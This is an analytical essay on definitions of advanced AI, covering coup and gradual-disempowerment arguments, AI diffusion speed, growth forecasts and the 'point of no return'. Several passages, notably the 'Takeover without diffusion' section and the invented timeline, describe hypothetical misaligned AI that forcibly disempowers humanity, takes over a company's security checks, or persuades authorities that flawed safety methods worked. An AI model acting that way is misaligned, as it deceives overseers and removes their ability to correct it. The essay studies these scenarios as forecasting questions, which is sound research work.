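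These claims are about who does the work and at what price, which definitions of remote-work AI cover. The term AGI fits them poorly, because a very expensive AGI would leave almost everyone in work, while a collection of cheap, specialised programs could replace most office staff without any of them being general. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that problems could start before people compete with autonomous AI, because they will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. Those teams might win even if their work reflected human values less well.

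But the later claims require more than AI that can do remote work. The fleet of AI remote workers imagined earlier could do only the work that earned 28% of the world's wages, so governments would still need people to do the rest. The extreme outcome requires machines that can do nearly everything, including farming and policing.

### Rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation

In arguments about coups, AI's obedience is a danger. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power, because AI workers could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate once limited rulers. The argument assumes that taking or keeping power requires many people's cooperation, that some of them would refuse, and that AI could do their jobs. It also assumes that a small group could gain control of enough AI and would use it this way.

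If an illegal order requires the cooperation of 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing, somebody will almost certainly refuse. If AI does most of the work and the order requires only ten people, there is about a 90% chance that nobody will refuse. Real refusals aren't independent, because one officer's refusal may encourage others, but that is another reason the number of people needed matters.

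Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government can't treat people too badly if its police and soldiers come from the same population, since they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI could weaken this limit by replacing police and soldiers, and could also help the government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

Remote-work AI could replace a regime's analysts, censors and clerks, but not its soldiers, so the argument also needs military robots or a small force of loyal troops. The number of AI copies matters more than their general intelligence, because a ruler needs enough to staff whole ministries. Developers could make coups harder by training AI to refuse illegal orders, though the AI would then no longer do everything its users asked.

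### Do votes, laws and ownership still protect people?

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would keep their legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for AI agents called the "A-corp", answers the worry about disempowerment partly by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how those powers could lose their effect. Institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive. People then lose the expertise they would need to challenge the machines' decisions, which makes bypassing them seem even more reasonable. Voters could still remove a government, but the new one would depend on the same systems for advice. Voters would therefore lose influence, though if they noticed, they could elect a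 government that promised to train more human experts.

In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and eventually outnumber human voters. But people would first have to pass laws that allowed this.

Ownership is a stronger objection. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, humans can tax them. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, since few own much capital, but he doubts that everyone could. Truthful advisers would warn the leaders of a few countries and AI companies that they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely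 than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Rob Wiblin raised the point about ownership when he interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud argues that competition can create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives two replies. First, the English landed aristocracy owned capital but still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Second, if the state taxes AI and distributes the proceeds, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has no other income if these are taken away, whereas a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living.

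Davidson seems right that the argument doesn't show how everyone would lose, since the aristocrats lost out to other people. It makes a much stronger case that most people could lose their influence. For them, it may make little difference whether power passes to a few hundred owners or to nobody in particular.

Davidson also asks why handing decisions to AI counts as a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might get them more of what they want. Someone who thinks only results matter will find the milder outcome attractive. To call it a catastrophe, one has to claim that people's control over their future is valuable in itself, or that the good results won't last without it.

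### Earlier machines and earlier revolts

People have feared losing their jobs to machines before, and new jobs appeared. Kulveit and colleagues argue, much as Mazeika and colleagues do, that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. As before, this argument is convincing only for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People would notice what was happening and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have used strikes to demand rules on AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union and China, for example, have very different institutions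 from the United States.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they think AI-equipped security forces might prevent it. Jedlička's history also doesn't show that resistance succeeds, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People will have this leverage if they resist early, but they may lose it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, if they wait until machines can do their jobs.

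### Processes that people could stop by agreeing

Most of these cases don't fit the definition of prepotence well, because AI is prepotent only if people couldn't stop the change even by agreeing unanimously. For most of the time that institutions are becoming less dependent on people, unanimous agreement could still stop the process. A dictator's AI police aren't prepotent either, since unanimous agreement would include the dictator. Some processes could become prepotent later. In one version of the Production Web, the obstacle is political at first, because governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the people who depend on them. By the end, everyone agrees that the companies should be stopped, but people can no longer stop them.

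Critch and Krueger use the term "extinctive AI" for the case they set aside, in which humanity dies out even though it could have prevented this throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more suitable test for cases in which people survive. It counts people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Because the means must be realistic, a billion people who could free themselves only by all acting on the same morning, with no way to arrange it, would count as permanently disempowered, although they would not be facing a prepotent AI.

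### Is this misalignment?

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well any system, whether an AI model or an institution, satisfies what humans want. By that standard, a government that neglects its citizens because it no longer needs their taxes is misaligned, even if every machine it uses follows its instructions perfectly. This wider usage emphasises that each AI system can do its job correctly while the institutions around it drift away from what people want.

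However, using "misalignment" to include institutions that fail people stretches the word too far to be useful in a risk argument. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes, which would count as misalignment although it had nothing to do with AI. The wider usage also obscures disagreements. Davidson says that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or end in concentrated power. Under the wider usage, it is true by definition that gradual disempowerment relies on misalignment, but if the word means AI systems pursuing unintended ends, this is a substantial claim that Kulveit and colleagues reject.

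The remedies differ too. Better training might have prevented the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, but no improvement in training would give the government in the budget example a reason to care about its workers. It is clearer to call the coup misuse, the flash war a failure of coordination, and the gradual case a loss of human influence. A borderline case would be a company that secretly trained the AI it sold to an army to obey the company's chief executive. The generals could fairly call the system misaligned because it would be pursuing an end they did not intend, although it would be working as its developers designed it.

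## Do these definitions assume that AI will spread quickly?

A government stops needing its workers only after machines have taken over most of their jobs. Arguments about disempowerment and coups therefore depend on diffusion, the spread of AI into wide use, as do most forecasts of sudden growth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, however fast the technology improves. If they are right, anyone who defines advanced AI by rapid change is assuming that AI will spread quickly, which still has to be shown.

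### Why adoption might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They distinguish between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption, which happen at different speeds. A laboratory might improve a model in months, but turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and an industry may need decades to reorganise around that product.

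Narayanan's conference slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, list what slows each stage. Researchers crowd around popular ideas. Developers find that a system that can do a task once can't do it reliably. Training, reorganisation and legal change then cause further delays.

His example is the electrification of factories. Owners who merely replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant putting up a new building. Narayanan thinks slow adoption also holds back invention, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

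Radiology illustrates the gap between what AI can do and the effect it has. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He says the forecasts don't seem to rest on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI.

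Some delays are outside any one company's control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also point out that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but their clients don't get justice any faster.

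*AGI is not a milestone* treats OpenAI's definition of AGI as a description of the world rather than of a system. It calls it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. The paper argues that no simulation captures enough of the world's complexity, so until people have adopted AI everywhere, we won't know whether it could do the work even in theory. On this view, an impact-based label can be applied only in retrospect.

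This claim is too strong for potential-effect definitions. A vaccine trial is good evidence of what the vaccine would do if people took it, even though it can't show whether the vaccine will end an epidemic, which depends on how many people take it.

### The same AI in two worlds

An argument begs the question if one of its premises already contains the conclusion, so that people who doubt the conclusion have no reason to accept the premise. A definition can't beg the question by itself, as the case of prepotent AI showed, but an argument that uses one can. For example, someone might define transformative AI as AI that has rapidly changed the economy, forecast that it will arrive by 2035, and conclude that the economy will change rapidly by 2035. A reader who expects AI to spread slowly should reject the forecast, even if the technology impresses her.

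One way to test whether a definition assumes anything about speed is to compare two worlds that receive the same AI on the same day. People finish adopting it in five years in one world and in forty in the other. In both, full adoption makes the economy four times as large as it would otherwise have been, and ordinary growth continues at 3% a year. If a definition labels the AI differently in the two worlds, it depends on how quickly the AI spreads.

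| Definition | Adoption in 5 years | Adoption in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brings about a transition as large as the industrial revolution | Qualifies within years | Qualifies within decades |
| Actually makes growth ten times faster | Qualifies | Never qualifies |
| Would make growth ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable | Qualifies at once | Qualifies at once |
| Can "readily" perform almost all cognitive tasks | Qualifies at once, if companies could adapt within a year | The same |

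The comparison with the industrial revolution sets no deadline, so it passes the test if a fourfold gain is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the comparison. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described AI as a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution". The industrial revolution was slow by the standards of recent AI forecasts. *AGI is not a milestone* puts its annual growth at less than 3% on average and attributes its importance to how many decades the growth lasted. So it's a mistake to cite Narayanan and Kapoor as denying that transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense will ever exist.

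Under the actual-growth version, whether AI counts as transformative depends on how quickly people adopt it. With adoption in five years, the economy grows by about 36% a year, above the 30% that a tenfold acceleration requires. With adoption in forty years, it grows by a little under 7% a year. The AI and the eventual gain are the same in both cases, but the AI counts as transformative only in the first. In this example, people would have to finish adopting it within about six years for growth to reach 30%. A forecast that uses this definition therefore depends partly on what managers, regulators and builders do, so evidence about AI models alone can't support it.

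### "Wherever profitable" and "readily"

Cotra's version of the growth definition avoids the problem by supposing that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Whether software meets the definition therefore doesn't depend on how quickly people actually adopt it.

Whether an AI is profitable, though, depends on which laws and payment rules we assume. A hospital might profit from an AI that reads scans only if insurers agreed to pay for it and the law allowed a machine to sign the report. If we assume today's rules, the AI isn't profitable and adds nothing to the imagined growth, but it adds a lot if we assume the rules change to suit it. This choice alone could lead someone to very different dates for transformative AI.

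Davidson's wording partly addresses this. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the necessary engineering and change their working methods, and if they could finish within a year by making it a priority. The definition therefore excludes tasks that AI could do only after years of restructuring.

This moves part of the delay from after the milestone to before it. By the same standard, electric motors could not readily have powered a factory if its owner needed three years to rebuild it for them. Someone who doubts that AI will spread quickly might accept Davidson's definition but expect AI to meet it much later than he does.

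The clause leaves out the time organisations take to decide to adopt AI. If a tenth of the remaining companies made AI a priority each year, about 65% would have done so after ten years and 88% after twenty, even though all of them could have adopted it within a year. The clause also doesn't specify how to treat a legal ban.

Cotra and Davidson thus avoid assuming fast diffusion when they define their terms. The assumption comes back when someone uses the terms to predict what will happen:

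1. By 2040 there will be AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable.
2. Within a few years, people will use it in most of those places.
3. So the world economy will grow about ten times faster in the 2040s.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny line 2. The argument begs the question if its author treats line 3 as part of what "transformative" means, but not if they state line 2 and defend it.

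The same gap exists in forecasts about jobs. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. If a reader accepts this forecast about ability and thinks there is a 40% chance that employers would hand over most of those jobs within five years of getting such AI, the two estimates together give only a 20% chance that this happens by 2039.

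### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson recognizes this gap and distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is about how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass those of humans. Impact takeoff is about how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, to having a transformative one. He thinks impact takeoff probably matters more, but he finds it harder to forecast, and his figures for it leave out several possible delays. He estimates that AI will take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, but this refers to what AI could readily automate. Using the estimate to forecast how fast the economy will change implicitly assumes line 2.

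AI's impact could grow faster or slower than its capabilities. If AI improves suddenly but regulations and safety concerns keep it out of most workplaces, and these obstacles disappear gradually over many decades, its impact will grow slowly. But if the delays get shorter as AI becomes more capable, a gradual improvement in capabilities could have an abrupt effect.

Davidson measures impact takeoff as the time between the first year of 5% world economic growth and the first year of 20% growth. Even 5% would be unusual. When he wrote the report, annual growth had last exceeded 5% in 2006, and the five-year average had last exceeded it in 1974.

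He also discusses a measure from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The name is confusing here because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which would be the fastest growth in history and is far faster than anything Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Two people who agree that takeoff will be slow may therefore expect very different rates of growth.

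### Unlimited thinking with the same machines

Limited physical resources, as well as slow diffusion, can keep capable AI from having a large impact. In Davidson's growth model, if the world's physical capital and technology stay fixed, an unlimited increase in cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold, however long people wait. For example, building a house takes timber, land and cranes, which extra planning can't replace.

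A simplified formula, which is not Davidson's own, shows how a limit like this can arise. Let *K* be physical capital and *L* cognitive labour, both equal to 1 today:

output = 1 / (0.5/√*K* + 0.5/√*L*)²

As *L* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5 as long as capital stays the same.

| Cognitive labour, compared with today | Output, compared with today |
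|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times |

The first tenfold increase in labour more than doubles output, while going from 100 to 1,000 times the original amount adds only about 14%. Davidson similarly says that going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might fall well short of doubling GDP.

The result assumes that the economy puts all this labour to use, so it would hold even if diffusion were instant. It is still compatible with forecasts of a great transition. An economy growing at 30% a year would become four times as large in a little over five years, which few people would call a small change. AI could also design better technology and help to build more machines. In the formula, ten times as much capital raises the ceiling from four to forty. Growth after the first few years would then depend on how quickly people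 and robots could build factories and power stations, a factor missing from arguments based only on AI's intelligence.

### What economists expect

Economists' estimates of AI's economic effects differ enormously, mostly because they assume different things about the AI. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks affected by AI by the average cost saving on each. The share was small partly because he assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate only some of the tasks AI could do within the decade. A calculation like this can take slow adoption for granted, just as a forecast of explosive growth can take fast adoption for granted. His result is weak evidence about AI that could do most jobs, which he wasn't trying to model.

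In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether such AI could make economic growth ten times faster. Their main reason for thinking it could is that AI workers, unlike human ones, can be bought. An economy with more output can afford more chips to run more AI workers, which produce more output. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was not justified. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among the open questions.

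Charles Jones emphasises "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else because the economy can't do without them. This applies the fixed-proportions limit on research to the whole economy. If AI made a fifth of all production free, output could rise by at most 25%. *AGI is not a milestone* similarly claims that the weakest sector will limit long-run growth. Narayanan and Kapoor answer "maybe" when they ask whether AGI could eventually bring 10% annual growth, because they don't see how it would remove enough of the obstacles.

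*Can AI Revive Japan's Productivity?* (Nomura, 2026) estimates that AI could raise Japan's total factor productivity growth from 0.5% to 1.1% a year between 2020 and 2040. Growth would slightly more than double, which is less than the three- to fivefold increase over historical averages that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require for transformative AI. Even this increase depends on affordable electricity, domestic investment and broad reform in Japan, which have little to do with how intelligent the models become.

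The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to a rise in annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After fifty years, that would make an economy about 28% larger than it would otherwise have been. Cowen was also among the commentators who thought in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 was already AGI, so a person can believe both that AGI has arrived and that it will add half a percentage point to growth.

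The writers at the AI Futures Project expect something very different. In 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they have since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing down research and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe even this cautious plan as having "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Whether that refers to the size of the economy or to its growth rate, growth would pass 30% within four years, which almost any economist would call explosive.

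### How much do people use AI?

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people. No earlier general-purpose technology reached so many people within four years of its launch as a consumer product. This growth would refute the argument that AI will diffuse slowly if diffusion meant only having access to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Surveys can also overstate how much professionals rely on AI. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked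 it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

One of their arguments is now out of date. They dismissed the claim that ChatGPT had spread at record speed, on the grounds that it gained its first 100 million users in about two months but took another year to reach 200 million. OpenAI's figure is now six times that. Still, user counts don't measure how much people use ChatGPT, since someone who asks it one question a week counts the same as someone who has it do half her job.

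Data on working time are more informative. Narayanan's slides cite estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. Morikawa (2026) surveyed workers in the Japanese machinery industry and found that 34% used AI at the end of 2025. On average, these users applied it to 12% of their tasks, did those tasks 20% more efficiently and became about 4% more productive overall. Averaged over users and non-users, the gain was about 1.4%.

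Morikawa projects that AI will add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the industry's productivity growth over the next several years, a respectable contribution for a single technology. Raising the world economy's growth from its recent rate of about 3% a year to 30% would take an addition nearly seventy times as large as the upper figure. Neither set of data showed anything close to transformative AI by the actual-growth definition.

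These figures don't settle how fast adoption will be from now on. Most of them describe people chatting with a model, and they predate the agents of 2026, which can work for hours without help. Both sides should also expect a slow start, because fast and slow adoption can look similar at first. If AI did 1% of all work and its share doubled every year, it would do only 8% after three years but 64% after six. If its share instead grew by one percentage point a year, it would do 4% after three years and 7% after six. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues on these grounds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

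### Can AI do the work of adoption?

The best reason to think that earlier technologies are a poor guide is that AI may be able to help companies adopt it. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but AI may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and draw up new procedures. A drop-in remote worker might need few new procedures, because companies already know how to use employees. This is one way Davidson's delays could shrink as AI improves.

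One critic, theahura (2026), goes further in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If AI can't yet do a task, companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

This seems right about delays caused by the work itself, but it is less convincing about delays caused by the need for permission, trust or agreement. If a hospital needs one year of engineering and four years of trials and approvals before it can rely on a new system, AI that did all the engineering instantly would shorten the wait from five years to four. An AI could write an excellent plan for modernising air traffic control, but airlines, unions and governments would still have to accept it. AI may help with some of these delays too, for example by supplying better evidence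 of safety, but it can't give people's agreement for them unless they let it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat such obstacles as permanent. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan) announced a research organisation called STABL to study them. The three think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, but they also want institutions to reform. For instance, if clinical trials are delaying new medicines, they ask whether computer simulation or different rules could speed up testing. The history of electricity therefore doesn't determine how fast AI will spread, and it would spread faster if governments followed this advice.

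### The exception for self-improvement

Alexander also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, traces the main disagreement to a different prediction, that AI will start to improve itself recursively within two to ten years and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make most claims about what AI can't do irrelevant.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for them, because a better technical design can't overcome obstacles that lie outside the system. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan was presenting this exception more prominently, saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.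 He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

The first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI does well on research tasks with easily checked answers, but that in their own open-ended tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists other 2026 essays on the same theme, including one on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers and why they think it won't.

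The two sides have come closer on which evidence matters, though not on what it will show. They had already written a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating around the time that AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year growth. But both sides agreed that AI's economic impact would be comparable to that of the internet, that alignment was unsolved, and that nobody should let AI control critical systems autonomously or improve itself without monitoring (Kapoor et al., 2025). They could support those measures without agreeing on a date for transformative AI.

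### Takeover without diffusion

Some arguments about risk don't depend on line 2. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulations prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned AGI suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity. In that case impact takeoff is very fast even though diffusion has barely begun. The system would need enough computing power and some way to act on the world, but hospitals, law firms and machinery makers would not need to have adopted it. If it arose inside an AI company, only that company would need to adopt it, and AI companies are among the most eager adopters of AI.

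The replicator imagined earlier is another example, since people would only have to release it once. The definition of prepotent AI therefore doesn't assume that AI will spread through the economy, although it does assume that the AI's effects will spread and that nobody can stop them.

Slow diffusion is a much better objection to arguments that depend on AI replacing people. The Production Web requires AI to run most of industry, and in *Gradual Disempowerment* governments lose interest in their citizens only once most tax revenue comes from AI. If that takes fifty years instead of five, voters and workers will have longer to respond while their cooperation still matters. This weakens any version of these arguments in which people have no time to respond, but it doesn't refute the arguments altogether, since Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be gradual anyway.

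Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their case has separate economic and safety parts, and they say a reader can coherently accept the first without the second. The economic part is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety part is that people can control AI even without aligning it, which they think isn't particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Someone convinced that AI will take forty years to transform the economy therefore still needs a reason other than the history of electricity to believe that no system will escape control in the meantime.

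## Would the effects show before it is too late to act?

The world economy could look ordinary while people were losing control of AI, so anyone who waited for growth to speed up before taking the danger seriously might act too late. Kokotajlo raised this objection in 2020 against Cotra's growth-based definition of transformative AI and other attempts to date advanced AI by economic growth. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that this may come years before the harm itself.

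Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, imagines a superhuman AI agent that its builders still keep isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The rivals' systems might need years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to stop them. In another example, weak and narrow systems make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing the technology down. These systems aren't prepotent, because people could stop them if everyone agreed to, but they could still take us past the point of no return, which depends on what people can achieve in practice.

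### Why danger might come before growth

Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of better AI. Each comes some time after AI gains the abilities that cause it. Suppose that in 2030 AI gains the abilities that speed up growth, and they take six years to affect output. If it gains dangerous abilities in 2032, and these take a year to have their effect, the point of no return comes in 2033, three years before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years later, and that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why.

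The effects might not show in time, partly because of price. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a political faction that wants power might pay $1 million a day for a single very capable system. If an office worker costs $250 a day, that system costs 4,000 times as much. Even if its price fell tenfold every year, it would take about three and a half years to become competitive for office work.

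Politics and war can also move faster than industry. Companies have to design products, test them and build factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Besides, world output measures how much the world produces, not who controls it. Kokotajlo lists several ways in which influence could shift while output stays on its usual path:

- An unaligned system persuades the authorities that the faulty method used to make it safe has worked.
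- Rival superpowers keep their best AI research to themselves, so it never reaches the market.
- Persuasion software damages public debate so badly that governments can't deal with AI safety.
- Someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be easier than speeding up the economy.

The first of these looks harder than it did in 2020, because an unaligned system would now have many more people to win over. Kokotajlo could then describe the opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for laws to limit the pace of AI development.

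Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It does show that a huge transfer of power can happen without world output growing any faster, though this one took about two centuries.

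One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so it should speed up economic growth somewhat before it can cause a disaster. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and by then it might also have the abilities needed for at least one disaster. The strength of this reply depends on how many abilities a disaster requires. Suppose AI gains abilities in random order, and there are five separate routes to disaster. If each route requires two particular abilities, there is about a 38% chance that AI will have both abilities for at least one route by the time it can do 30% of tasks. If each requires five, the chance is about 1%.

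### Late signals and locked-in effects

Davidson uses GDP to measure AI's impact, partly because it tends to rise with military power and technological progress. But he acknowledges in the *Takeoff speeds report* that economic measures lag behind capabilities, and that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. In his extreme case, a sudden takeover happens while regulation still keeps AI out of the economy, so there is no economic warning. He prefers to track capabilities directly, though he admits that most of his capability measures aren't easy to observe.

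In his footnote about "locked in" impact, Muehlhauser compares AI with the industrial revolution, whose effects may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. The point of no return comes when people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. A transition can be locked in without being past that point, because an enormous change need not be bad. Even if nobody could have prevented industrialisation in 1810, parliaments still had decades to decide how long children could work in factories.

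### One timeline, three dates

An invented timeline shows how far apart the dates can be:

| Date | What happens | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | A company finishes training AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. The company uses it only for its own research. | 3% |
| June 2031 | The AI has trained successors that have an unintended aim. They run the company's security and check one another's work, and people can no longer regain control. | 3% |
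| March 2033 | The company releases one of the successors, and other firms start to adopt it. | 4% |
| 2034 to 2036 | Adoption spreads. | 6%, then 10%, then 18% |
| 2037 | Growth is ten times its old rate. | 30% |

Under a potential-effect definition, the AI is transformative in January 2030, 17 months before the point of no return. Under an actual-effect definition, nobody can call it transformative until 2037. A government that waited for growth of even 6% would act about three years too late. The potential-effect definition allows enough time for a warning, but only the company's staff could have known that the AI met it.

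The seven-year gap between potential and actual effect is not unusually long by current estimates. Alexander considers a similar gap, between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.

The three dates could also fall in a different order. If persuasion software had ruined public debate by 2028, the point of no return would have come first. If people lost their influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the point of no return might not come until long after growth had sped up. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* asks whether AI's first large effects will be on the economy, science, people's understanding of the world, or power. Faster economic growth is a useful warning mainly if AI affects the economy first.

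### The trouble with a point of no return

Nobody can observe a point of no return, because that would require knowing what people could have achieved if they had tried. Even in hindsight, people can disagree about when it passed. Kokotajlo thinks it was fairly clear by 1700 that Western powers would come to dominate the world. Someone else might choose 1500, or a date after 1800 because China and most of the African interior were still independent in 1700. If no catastrophe happens, we may never find out whether people kept control or were just lucky.

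The point of no return may not have a single date, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, because people could lose influence gradually. If their ability to reduce the risk fell by 10% a year from 2030, they would have lost half of it by about 2037 and nine-tenths by about 2052. Which year marked the point of no return would depend on what counts as losing "most" of it.

People who agree about the technology but disagree about its danger will give different dates for the point of no return. Two forecasters might both see a 60% chance of AI that can do most remote work by 2035. If one thinks such AI would have a 50% chance of taking humanity past the point of no return almost at once, and the other puts this at 1%, then, considering no other causes, the first will give a 30% chance of passing that point by 2035 and the second 0.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can control AI without aligning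 it, might not expect such a point at all. A forecast of the point of no return therefore includes a judgement about how dangerous AI is, so it can't be independent evidence for that judgement.

Kokotajlo answers that an imprecise definition of what we care about is better than a precise definition of something else. This is reasonable for someone planning a career in AI safety, a use he had in mind, because they need to know how long their work could still matter. It is less helpful when people who disagree about the risk want evidence that both sides would accept.

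### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's test for slow takeoff can provide such evidence. The test is met if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling. The four years must end before the one year begins, because any four-year period that includes a one-year doubling would normally be a doubling too. He adds that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one.

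Anyone can apply the test to published statistics, whatever they think about the danger. AI Impacts applied it to the past to check whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, it found one plausible precedent, around the time of the agricultural revolution. The industrial revolution was gradual by this standard. In Davidson's figures, the doubling time of world output fell from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913, so each doubling took a little over a third as long as the one before.

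The test can be sensitive to small differences in growth, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy then begins when AI produces about as much as people do. If human output also grows by 3% a year, the economy will have grown about 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. But if AI output quadruples every year, the economy will have grown only about 1.7-fold, and takeoff is not slow, even though AI improves at a steady rate in both cases.

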